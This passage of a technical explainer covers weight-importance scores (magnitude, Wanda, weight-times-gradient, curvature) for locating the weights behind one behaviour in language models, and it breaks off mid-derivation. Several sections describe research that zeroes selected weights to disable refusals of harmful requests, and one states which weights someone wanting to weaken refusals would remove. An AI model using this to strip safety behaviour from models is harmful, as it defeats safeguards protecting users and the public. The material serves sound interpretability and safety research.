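# Magnitude, activation-weighted, gradient and second-order scores for finding the weights behind one behaviour in a language model

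## Removing a weight and measuring what changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that training has adjusted. An importance score, also called a saliency, estimates how much the network depends on each weight. Engineers devised these scores to make networks smaller by pruning, which means setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero. More recently, researchers have used the same scores to look for the weights behind one behaviour, such as solving arithmetic problems or declining a dangerous request. The four families of scores use the size of a weight, its size times the activity of its input, the weight times the slope of the loss, and the curvature of the loss. It is not obvious which of them, if any, finds weights that serve one behaviour rather than language ability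 in general.

All four families stand in for the same experiment: remove a weight and measure what changes.

### Layers, responses and loss

Nearly all the weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, its input activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a list of outputs, y = Wx. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when there are two inputs. The weight Wᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, connects input j to output i. Setting it to zero subtracts exactly Wᵢⱼxⱼ from output i. Every later layer then receives slightly different inputs, so the effect on the model's final answer is much harder to work out.

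Linear layers account for around 99% of a language model's parameters, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, the layers come in stacked blocks. Each block of the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B has seven weight matrices: four in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in the MLP part, which processes each position separately. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, confine their search to these seven. A single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns already holds about 16.8 million weights. (The vocabulary varies. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, call one entry of such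 a matrix a "neuron". Here a weight is one number, and a neuron in the usual sense has a whole row of them.)

To put a behaviour into numbers, researchers collect examples of it, each a prompt and a response. The model assigns the response a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

ℓ = −log p(response | prompt)

A response has a loss ℓ of about 0.7 if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05. So if zeroing a weight raises the loss on a set of refusals, those refusals have become less likely. The loss L for a dataset is the average of ℓ over its examples. The choice of dataset matters as much as the formula for the score, because the same weight can have a large effect on L for arithmetic problems and hardly any for ordinary conversation.

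### The loss when a weight goes to zero

Most of this work goes back to the definition of saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989), where a parameter's saliency is the change in the loss caused by deleting it. The paper notes that deleting each parameter in turn and re-evaluating the loss would be too laborious, even though its network had only about 2,600 parameters. According to *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), this procedure requires one pass over the data for each weight, plus one for the intact network. A model with eight billion weights would need about eight billion passes. Practical scores therefore predict the change in loss from quantities measured on the intact network.

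One such quantity is the gradient, which has one entry per weight, gᵢ = ∂L/∂wᵢ, the slope of the loss as that weight changes and all others stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the entries. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Its diagonal entry hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves along weight i, and an off-diagonal entry measures how much a change in weight j alters the slope along weight i. The Hessian's size is a problem because it grows with the square of the number of weights. Le Cun and colleagues called the Hessian of their small network enormous at 6.5 million terms. For eight billion weights, it has around 6 × 10¹⁹.

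The Taylor expansion combines the two. If every weight wᵢ moves by an amount δᵢ, the loss changes by

L(w + δ) − L(w) = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Zeroing weight i means moving it by δᵢ = −wᵢ. If only that weight moves, and one ignores the higher-order terms, then

change in loss ≈ −wᵢgᵢ + ½wᵢ²hᵢᵢ

For a weight of 0.5, where the loss has a slope of −0.2 and a curvature of 0.8, the gradient term predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.1, and the curvature term adds another 0.1. A score that uses only one of these terms includes only half of the predicted rise.

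The predicted effect of setting several weights to zero together is the sum of the single-weight predictions plus an interaction term, ½wᵢwⱼhᵢⱼ, for each ordered pair of different weights in the set. These terms come from the off-diagonal part of the Hessian. Shapira and colleagues point out that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, while two with large scores may be partly redundant, so that removing both raises the loss by less than the sum of their scores. Scoring each weight separately does not account for either case.

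The size of the change also matters, because a Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes and setting a weight to zero may not be one. Le Cun and colleagues compared the predicted loss with the actual loss as they deleted more and more of their network. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, and then diverged, which they attributed to the neglected interactions and higher-order terms. Localisation removes far fewer weights than that, which makes the approximation safer but doesn't guarantee it, since Shapira and colleagues note that even a handful of weights can lie along a direction in which the loss curves steeply.

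The early pruning papers dropped the gradient term because they worked with networks trained to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Scores for language models often keep it. The reason given in *MoreauPruner* (2024) is that the scoring data lie outside the training data, so the gradient on them is not zero. This argument looks stronger when the scoring data show only one behaviour, such as refusals. Training lowered the loss on a huge mixture of text, and a gradient that averages to zero over that mixture can be far from zero on refusals alone.

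Each family of score keeps a different part of the expansion:

- Magnitude scores keep only the w² in the curvature term. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, observe that this amounts to assuming equal curvature in every direction.
- Weight-times-activation scores, of which Wanda is the best known, keep a diagonal curvature term, but for the error in the layer's own output and not for the final loss.
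- Weight-times-gradient scores, such as SNIP, keep the gradient term and drop the curvature.
- Curvature-based scores in their classical form drop the gradient term and keep the Hessian term, on the diagonal or in full, sometimes with the Fisher information (the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood) as a cheap stand-in for the Hessian.

### Compression and localisation

Researchers first used these scores to compress models by finding and deleting the weights that matter least to overall performance. Sun and colleagues used the Wanda score to zero half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-65B without retraining. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 66.97% to 66.67%.

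Localisation, unlike pruning for size, looks for weights that matter most to one behaviour and little to anything else. For refusals of harmful requests, Wei and colleagues aimed to find weights with high influence on safety data and low influence on general data. Localisation also removes far fewer weights than pruning for size. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, zero between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters. Shapira and colleagues zero 1,000 weights out of billions, which is fewer than one row of one matrix contains.

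A score's success in compression is weak evidence that it can find the weights behind one behaviour. To halve a model successfully, a score only has to rank the dispensable weights in the bottom half. Shuffling the ranks within the top half would produce the same pruned model. Localisation depends on the order at the very top, which compression benchmarks don't test.

Even a score that ranks the top weights correctly may pick out weights that everything depends on. The clearest case is super weights, single weights whose removal wrecks an entire model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the known super weights of a small open model, OLMo-1B. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from about 61% to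 27%, close to guessing. They also ran 1,000 text samples through the model, and weights at the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in activity every time. A perfect compression score would rank such weights first on any dataset, including arithmetic and refusals, so they are false positives when the goal is to localise one behaviour. Wei and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Llama2-7B-chat. Removing the weights that scored highest on refusal examples destroyed the refusals, but average accuracy on six general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

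Compression results also tend to be averages. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) collects earlier findings that compression disproportionately harms rare examples, knowledge-intensive tasks, long contexts and lower-resource languages, and aggregate metrics can obscure this harm. A compressed model with a good average score may therefore have lost a particular behaviour, and the score doesn't show which weights that behaviour needed.

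### The two-sided test

Localisation starts from two datasets. The target set contains prompts and responses that show the behaviour. The preservation set, which some papers call utility or retain data, contains examples of general language use. Orgad and colleagues, who study how models produce harmful answers, use 412 harmful requests as their target set, with responses from a version of the same model whose refusals they had disabled. Their preservation set is 412 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca collection, with safety-related material filtered out.

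Every weight then gets two scores, one on each set. The usual way to combine them is the set difference: take the top q% of weights by target score and strike out any that are also in the top p% by preservation score. In symbols,

S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_preservation(p)

For example, if a row of a matrix has 4,096 weights, with q at 1% and p at 5%, about 41 weights make the first list and about 205 make the second. If 30 of the 41 are also on the second list, 11 remain as candidates.

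These 11 are still only candidates, because their effect has so far only been predicted. Shapira and colleagues say they use the scores only to select weights, and that their causal evidence comes from setting the selected weights to zero and measuring what the model then does. Both the target behaviour and general ability have to be measured, the former on fresh examples that weren't used for scoring. Weights count as behaviour-specific if zeroing them damages the target behaviour and leaves general ability nearly unchanged. Damage to the target behaviour means very little without the general-ability measurement, because a model that can no longer form sentences will also have stopped refusing, flattering and doing arithmetic.

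Researchers choose how much change counts as "nearly unchanged". When Orgad and colleagues tune p and q, they consider settings that push a harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, below 0.1, and take the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting gets that low, they accept the lowest harmfulness that loses no more than a tenth of the trivia accuracy. They then check the chosen model on a much wider range of benchmarks, including mathematics, code and instruction following. A stricter tolerance would give a smaller effect on the target, so it is often more informative to vary the number of zeroed weights and trace the whole trade-off. This trade-off is called separability, meaning how far one can damage a behaviour before general ability falls with it.

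Whether weights appear specific to one behaviour also depends on which abilities the researchers measure. Shapira and colleagues selected weights for sycophancy, here the habit of giving up a correct answer because the user doubts it or prefers a wrong one. Zeroing them reduced the habit on new questions and new phrasings, and scores for reading, factual recall and code stayed close to the original, so by the usual test the weights were specific to sycophancy. But the researchers also found that the model accepted corrections from reliable sources, such as experts and reference works, less often than before, which none of the standard benchmarks would have shown. The weights served a broader process of revising answers in light of new information.

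Even a clean result on both sides shows only that the weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient. Orgad and colleagues note that if one keeps only the weights their method selects and zeroes all the others, the model collapses, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, knowledge and everything else that any answer requires. They compare the procedure to lesion studies in neuroscience. An injury that takes away a patient's speech shows that speech depends on the injured region, but it doesn't show that the region could produce speech by itself.

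If removing a set of weights stops a behaviour, this shows only that the set is needed in the network as it stands, with every other weight held fixed. When Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models further on 30 harmful examples, most of the lost behaviour came back. The test also applies to the set as a whole, so a group of 1,000 weights can pass it while containing many that contribute nothing. A null result doesn't establish that the weights are irrelevant. Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, warns that pruning may remove the components responsible for a behaviour while redundant computation elsewhere makes up for the loss, so the output looks normal.

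## Scores that need no gradient: weight magnitude and weight times activation

Magnitude and Wanda take the least computation of these scores because neither needs a backward pass, which computes gradients by working back from the loss through every layer while keeping the layers' activations in memory. Magnitude needs only the stored weights, and Wanda needs one forward pass over some sample text. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues computed the Wanda scores in 0.54 seconds, not counting the forward pass, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, a curvature-based method. On LLaMA-65B, the times were 5.6 seconds and about 22 minutes.

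Wanda also works well for compression. Zeroing half of LLaMA-7B's weights raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 when Wanda chose the weights, and to 7.22 with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the weights it keeps. Wanda needs very little data, and even with one text sample instead of the usual 128, the perplexity was 7.66. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B, halved it with six pruning methods and retrained each result on 50 billion tokens. Wanda gave the most accurate model, averaging 68.1% over eight benchmarks.

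### Magnitude

The magnitude score of a weight is its absolute value, |Wᵢⱼ|. Removing the smallest weights became a standard technique after a 2015 paper by Han, Pool, Tran and Dally, and it worked well on the networks of that time. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) shows that magnitude pruning minimises the total squared change in the weights, and that this equals the squared change in the layer's output only if the inputs are all equally large and uncorrelated. Inputs in language models are far from meeting these conditions. Using magnitude to remove half of LLaMA-7B's weights raised its perplexity to 17.29.

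A more basic problem for localisation is that the magnitude formula contains no data, so it gives the same ranking for arithmetic, refusals and French poetry. The set difference can't fix this, because the target list and the preservation list come from the same ranking. If p is at least as large as q, every weight on the target list is also on the preservation list, and nothing remains. If p is smaller, the weights between the top p% and the top q% remain, and these are the same for every behaviour.

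Magnitude can therefore serve only as a baseline or control, as it does in the tests of WAGLE, a method for choosing which weights to edit to make a model forget something. If a score that uses data does no better than selecting the largest weights, using the data has not improved the selection.

### The size of the change in fine-tuning

One version of magnitude can be specific to a behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Given copies from before and after, one can score each weight by how far it moved:

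|Wᵢⱼ(after) − Wᵢⱼ(before)|

If developers fine-tuned a model to refuse dangerous requests, the weights that changed most are plausible candidates for the refusal weights. But a typical round of fine-tuning also teaches format and tone, so the score mixes those changes with the ones for refusal. The score can't be used for skills the model learned in its original training, such as much of its arithmetic, because there is no "before" copy to compare with.

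A weight can also change a lot during training without having a large effect. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that barely affects the loss can move about as far as one that affects it a lot. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the steep curvature at super weights holds back their updates during training. If so, the weights a model most depends on may be among those that move least.

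There is little direct evidence. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on science questions using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They found the 1,000 positions with the largest corrections, froze them and trained again. Accuracy was 62.77%, against 62.72% without the freeze, so training could evidently put the same skill elsewhere. This is a reason not to read much into the most-changed positions, but the experiment tested learning rather than removal. A better test of localisation would undo those 1,000 changes in the first fine-tuned model and check what it can no longer do. LoRA also makes single weights hard to score, because each entry of the correction depends on numbers it shares with the rest of its row and column.

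### Deriving the Wanda score

Wanda starts from a modest aim, which is to remove weights while changing the layer's own output as little as possible. Zeroing the weight Wᵢⱼ takes Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) away from output i at each token t (a token is a word or piece of a word). Squaring the change and adding it up over all tokens in the sample text gives

Σₜ Wᵢⱼ²xⱼ(t)² = Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖²

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the L2 norm of input j, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens. The square root of the whole expression is the Wanda score:

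Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

A small weight can thus outrank a large one if its input is large enough. If a weight of 0.1 multiplies an input with norm 20, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input with norm 1, the scores are 2 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, changing the output four times as much as removing the 0.5 weight would.

The score gives the exact change in the layer's output when one weight is removed. When several weights in the same row are removed, it leaves out the interaction terms WᵢⱼWᵢₖ(Xⱼ·Xₖ). Suppose two inputs always rise and fall together, and an output adds half of one and subtracts half of the other. Removing both weights changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output a lot. Wanda gives both weights a high score. Magnitude treats the inputs as uncorrelated and equally strong, Wanda uses their actual strengths but ignores the correlations,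 and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* shows that SparseGPT approximately accounts for both. Sun and colleagues also derive Wanda's formula by deleting the off-diagonal terms from SparseGPT's score.

### Ranking within each output row

Wanda then compares each weight only with others in the same row, which feed the same output. The derivation doesn't require this. One could add up the squared errors of all outputs and rank the whole matrix at once, but that would assume that an error of a given size is equally harmful in every output, and the layer's inputs don't show whether it is. Ranking within rows avoids this assumption by selecting the same share of weights from each output.

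The stronger argument for ranking within rows is empirical. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, ranking within rows instead of across each whole layer lowered perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26 for weight times activation, and from 17.29 to 13.41 for magnitude. They found no such benefit in image classifiers and suggest that it may be specific to language models.

Ranking weights within each row helps compression but makes it harder to isolate the weights behind one behaviour. With q at 1%, the target list includes 41 weights from every row of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, roughly 168,000 in all. A behaviour might depend on only a few dozen of the outputs, but the list would still include 41 weights for each of the others. Ranking the whole matrix at once would let some rows contribute more than others, but the rows with the largest weights would tend to contribute the most,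 whatever the behaviour.

### One number per input channel

The reason is visible in the formula. Take any weight and divide its score on the target set by its score on the preservation set:

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ(target)‖ / (|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ(preservation)‖) = ‖Xⱼ(target)‖ / ‖Xⱼ(preservation)‖

The weight cancels, so the ratio depends only on the input channel j and not on the output i. If a channel is three times as active on refusals as on ordinary text, all the weights in its column get a ratio of exactly 3, whether or not the outputs they feed lead to a refusal.

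A matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns has d_out × d_in scores, but only d_in numbers from the data go into them. Llama-3.1-8B has even fewer numbers from the data per weight because some matrices share their inputs. The query, key and value matrices all receive the same activations, and two of the three MLP matrices also share an input. Each block therefore gets 26,624 numbers from the data for its 218 million weights, or one for every 8,192 weights.

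A compression experiment by Sun and colleagues shows the limit directly. They compared weights only within the same input channel, using magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT's score in turn. All three gave a perplexity of 8.86, because each ranks the weights within a channel by magnitude.

How much of a problem this is depends on the matrix. The down-projection, the last matrix of the MLP, takes the MLP's own neurons as inputs. If a behaviour runs through particular neurons, a score that works one channel at a time could find them. Most of the other matrices take their inputs from the residual stream, the list of numbers that all the blocks read and update. Each of its channels is likely to carry a mix of many kinds of information.

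The Wanda formula also leaves out the loss, so a score reflects how active an input is but not whether that activity makes the response more likely. On a set of refused requests about weapons, a channel that responds to the topic of weapons will score as highly as an equally active channel that leads to the refusal. Only a preservation set with harmless questions about weapons would distinguish the two channels.

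### Activations that are large on almost any text

Some channels are very active whatever the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in a model's hidden state (the list of numbers each block passes to the next) can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. These values always appeared in the same two channels, or positions in the list, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They also varied little between texts, with the largest averaging 2,557 across 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141.

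Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from about 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead didn't change accuracy. The model depends on these activations, but their values carry almost no information about the particular text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations in the newer Qwen3-4B are also constant across tasks.

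Super weights appear to be the source of many massive activations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found them by running one text through a model and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projections. A super weight multiplies a spiking input and produces a spike in the output. The coordinates in Apple's summary of that work, *The Super Weight*, match positions where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. In Llama2-7B, the super weight is in row 2533 of an early down-projection, and 2533 is one of the two positions they found. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the match is at position 4743.

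These spikes distort a Wanda ranking. Suppose an input channel has the value 1,000 at one token of a 2,048-token text and 0.2 at all the others. Its norm is about 1,000, while a channel that stays at 0.2 throughout has a norm of about 9. Within a row, a weight on the spiking channel will therefore outrank a weight 100 times its size on the steady one. This happens in every row and on practically every dataset, so the same weights rank highest for arithmetic, refusals and any other behaviour.

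The effect should be greatest in the down-projection, because inputs from the residual stream to other matrices first go through normalisation, which shrinks the spikes. Those matrices have a related problem with outlier features, which are channels with fairly large values at many tokens rather than enormous values at a few. Sun and colleagues designed Wanda with these features in mind, because a compressed model has to keep the weights that multiply them.

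Subtracting one list of weights from the other removes much of the distortion. A channel that spikes equally on both datasets has a ratio near 1, and its weights appear on both lists, so the set difference removes them. MathNeuro uses this kind of score and subtraction to look for arithmetic weights.

Subtraction can still go wrong if the two datasets have texts of different lengths. A spike occurs once or twice per text, so the norm of a spiking channel grows with the number of texts, while the norm of an ordinary channel grows with the number of tokens. With 128 refusals of 50 tokens each and 128 documents of 2,048 tokens each, an ordinary channel's norm is about 6.4 times smaller on the refusals, but a spiking channel's norm is nearly the same on both. A channel with moderate spikes can then appear on the target list but not the preservation list, even though it has no connection with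 refusing. Using texts of similar length in both datasets avoids this.

Models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from about 7 to over 18,000, but that of Phi-4 rose only from 6.08 to 6.23, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Phi-4 is the more troubling case for Wanda because a massive activation raises the scores of the weights it reaches whether or not the model needs it, so some of Phi-4's high scores may belong to weights that do very little.

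Ranking weights by magnitude can miss super weights. Apple reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights from Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight, did only slight damage. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five models whose super weights nobody had listed, and this had no measurable effect.

### How far the data change the ranking

Apart from such extremes, Wanda rankings stay close to magnitude rankings. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) measured a rank correlation between the two scores of 0.938 in a middle layer of Qwen3-4B and 0.962 in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means an identical order. If the Wanda rankings for two behaviours both correlate this strongly with magnitude, their correlation with each other must be at least about 0.76 for the Qwen model and 0.85 for the Llama model.

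Changing the dataset leaves most pairs of weights in the same row in the same order, because the weights differ widely in size and most channels differ less in activity. For example, a weight of 0.1 ranks above a weight of 0.4 only if its input is more than four times as active. A new dataset swaps the two only if it moves the ratio of their input activities from below four to above four, or the reverse.

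However, a correlation over all weights mostly reflects the middle of the ranking, while localisation uses the top. Even when the correlation is high, the remaining differences can matter. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares models before and after pruning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. When 30% of Gemma 2's weights were removed, 79% of the features survived with Wanda and 21% with magnitude pruning. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 3, where 67% survived with Wanda and 52% with magnitude pruning.

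The evidence on changing the data comes from compression, where engineers call the sample text the calibration set. Drawing a new sample from the same source changes accuracy very little. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that the average accuracy of a half-pruned LLaMA 3.2 1B had a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points across five draws of 128 web texts. Changing the source affects accuracy somewhat more. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) found a gap of 2.4 points between the best and worst average accuracy of OPT-6.7B after Wanda pruning, across fifty calibration sets from several sources.

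Those averages hide much larger effects on single abilities. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used Wanda to remove 60% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and measured what share of its original scores the model kept:

| Calibration text | Code kept | Mathematics kept |
|---|---|---|
| General web text (C4) | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 34.5% | 52.9% |
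| Mixture with extra code | 47.4% | 37.9% |

This is the best evidence that the activation norms carry information about particular abilities. Calibrating on code preserved more than five times as much coding ability as calibrating on web text, and the scores could only have changed through those norms. But calibrating on mathematics problems preserved four times as much as web text did, which suggests that much of this information is common to technical text. The effect was also far weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of coding ability preserved rose from 1.3% with web text to 14.7% with the code-heavy mixture. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the influence of calibration text varies by task. It hardly affected judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but one pruned model's accuracy on Yelp reviews was 74% with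 Wikipedia text and around 60% with other sources.

Some behaviours may need calibration data of their own. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers did worse after Wanda removed half the weights. The researchers got better results by adding questions about common misconceptions to the calibration text, but they also changed how many weights each layer lost, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

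At 60% sparsity, the calibration text matters because it determines which weights fall just above or below the cutoff, so these results don't show how much it changes the top 1% of the ranking.

### Splitting channels into shared and task-only groups

Since the data enter Wanda one channel at a time, it makes sense to sort channels instead of weights. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, do this to keep a compressed model good at chosen tasks. They measure the norm of each input channel on general text and on task examples, and subtract:

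Δⱼ = ‖Xⱼ(general)‖ − ‖Xⱼ(task)‖

A channel is general-only if Δⱼ is above a threshold α, task-only if Δⱼ is below −α, and shared otherwise. Weights in a general-only channel keep their general score, those in a task-only channel keep their task score, and those in a shared channel get the sum of the two. The method then removes the lowest-scoring weights as usual.

On Qwen3-32B with half the weights removed, the new method averaged 68.4% accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for ordinary Wanda. Accuracy rose on medical and science questions but fell by about a third of a point on general knowledge, and perplexity on Wikipedia text got slightly worse, from 8.38 to 8.45. The average gain is small and may not come from the sorting, because the new method also used 128 task examples and the tests don't include a version of Wanda with those examples added to its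 calibration text.

Tian and colleagues also report that most weights in the lower layers are in shared channels and that task-only channels become more common in higher layers, which they interpret as specialisation. That may be right, but the threshold α is fixed and activations tend to grow with depth, so fewer channels would count as shared in higher layers even if the relative difference between the two datasets stayed the same. Dividing the norms instead of subtracting them would have avoided this problem.

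Adding the two scores favours shared channels, which is sensible if the aim is to keep a model useful. A search for behaviour-specific weights should instead discard the shared channels and keep the task-only ones as candidates. Each candidate channel still corresponds to a whole column of weights, which in the down-projection of Llama-3.1-8B means 4,096 weights, one for every output. To choose among those weights, a score needs to include what happens to each output later in the network, and a backward pass provides this information.

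## First-order scores: weight times gradient

First-order scores use a backward pass to estimate how the loss on the final response would change if a weight went to zero.

Let eᵢ(t) be the slope of the loss with respect to output i at token t. Output i contains the term Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t), so the gradient for the weight is

gᵢⱼ = Σₜ eᵢ(t) · xⱼ(t)

and the predicted change in loss from removing the weight is −Wᵢⱼgᵢⱼ. The input activity xⱼ also appears in the Wanda score, but the factor eᵢ is new, and it differs from row to row.

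If two weights of 0.5 share an input with the value 2 at a single token, Wanda gives both a score of 1. But if the loss on a refusal has a slope of −0.3 with respect to the first weight's output and 0.01 with respect to the second's, removing the first weight should raise the loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 and removing the second should lower it by 0.01, so only the first weight supports the refusal.

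At any one token, each weight's gradient is a number for its row times a number for its column. Summing over hundreds of tokens breaks this pattern, so each weight has its own number from the data, whereas Wanda uses only one per input channel.

First-order scores all share a unit, the change in the final loss, so one can compare weights from different rows, matrices and layers. Shapira and colleagues first protect the weights with the highest preservation scores in each matrix, then take the 1,000 highest target scores from the whole model. If the behaviour depends on a few outputs, the selected weights can be concentrated there. Wei and colleagues rank within rows, as Wanda does, and lose this advantage.

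Computing the gradient requires an additional backward pass, which is practical for a model with seven billion weights. A typical pruning experiment by Wei and colleagues on a model of that size took 0.2 hours on one GPU.

### The derivation of SNIP

SNIP, short for single-shot network pruning, reaches the same formula by way of on/off switches. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight wⱼ by a switch cⱼ, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is gone. The effect of a connection is the loss with every switch at 1, minus the loss with cⱼ at 0. To avoid a separate pass for every weight, they let the switches take values between 0 and 1 and use the slope at cⱼ = 1. The switch enters the network only through the product cⱼwⱼ, so

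∂L/∂cⱼ = wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ = wⱼgⱼ

This is the gradient term of the Taylor expansion with its sign reversed, because Lee and colleagues subtract the loss after removal from the loss before it. Their final score is |wⱼgⱼ| divided by the sum of |wg| over all weights. The division doesn't affect the ranking.

The slope with respect to a switch measures how the loss changes when a weight shrinks by a small percentage. If shrinking the weight by 1% raises the loss by 0.002, the score predicts that removing it will raise the loss by 0.2.

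Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for networks that hadn't been trained yet. They scored the random starting weights on one batch of about a hundred labelled images, kept the top-scoring connections and trained only those. They used the absolute value of the score because a connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction is worth keeping if training can still adjust its weight. That reasoning doesn't apply to a finished model that nobody will retrain. A weight that makes refusals less likely will keep doing so, so the sign of wⱼgⱼ is useful.

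Wei and colleagues changed SNIP in several ways when they applied it to trained language models. They compute the loss on the response alone, with the prompt as context. They remove the weights with the highest scores, whereas Lee and colleagues keep them. They also take the absolute value for each example before averaging, while Lee and colleagues average over the batch first.

### Signed and unsigned averages

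Whether scores are averaged before or after taking absolute values has a large effect on which weights score highest. For each example, let a = −wg be the predicted rise in the loss when the weight is removed. The weight supports the response if a is positive and suppresses it if a is negative. (Orgad and colleagues use wg without the minus sign, so the weights that support a behaviour get the most negative scores.) The table shows the scores of three weights on four refusals.

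| Predicted rise in loss on each refusal | Signed average | Absolute value of the average (Lee and colleagues) | Average of the absolute values (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Someone who wants to weaken refusals should remove the weight in the top row and keep the one in the middle row. Only the signed average distinguishes the two. An unsigned ranking would select both, and the effects of removing them would cancel out.

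The weight in the bottom row has no effect on the average loss, but every refusal depends on it. It might favour one way of phrasing a refusal over another. The average of absolute values ranks it highest, which is misleading when looking for refusal weights but helpful for finding weights to leave unchanged.

Orgad and colleagues therefore use signed scores on the target set, to find weights that actively help to produce harmful answers, and unsigned scores on the preservation set, to protect any weight that strongly influences ordinary answers in either direction. They also consider the sign noisier and harder to interpret on the preservation set. Protecting a weight unnecessarily is the less serious mistake, because it loses only one candidate for removal, while removing a weight needed for ordinary language can damage everything the model does. They tried different combinations and found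 that this one gave the best trade-off, and Shapira and colleagues adopted it for sycophancy.

The signed average also takes less computation. It requires only the gradient of the average loss, which can be computed for many examples at once, whereas the average of absolute values requires a separate gradient for each example.

### Responses that the model wrote itself

Signed scores can fail completely if the responses come from the model under study. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses y add up to 1, whatever the values of the weights. Therefore

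Σ p(y) · ∂log p(y)/∂wᵢ = Σ ∂p(y)/∂wᵢ = ∂(1)/∂wᵢ = 0

where the sums run over all responses. The left-hand side is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over responses drawn at random from the model. It is zero for every weight, and multiplying by the weight leaves it at zero. In practice researchers have a limited number of responses, so the signed average won't be exactly zero, but what remains is sampling noise.

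Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and one parameter sets the log-odds of refusing. The slope of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 0.1 for refusing and −0.9 for complying. In ten typical responses, the nine refusals contribute 0.9 in total and the one compliant answer contributes −0.9, so the signed average is zero even though this parameter controls the behaviour entirely. The average of the absolute values is 0.18.

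Unsigned SNIP scores don't cancel out when averaged over text that the model wrote itself, but on such text they behave much like a curvature score. If each wᵢgᵢ were squared instead of replaced by its absolute value, the average would be wᵢ² times the average squared gradient. The average squared gradients form the diagonal of the Fisher information, a common stand-in for curvature. Squaring gives more influence to rare examples with very large gradients, but otherwise the two averages should rank weights in a similar order.

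Filtering the responses brings the signed average back. Let P be the total probability of all responses that show the behaviour. If one keeps only those responses, each has a probability of p(y)/P among the ones that remain, and the average gradient is

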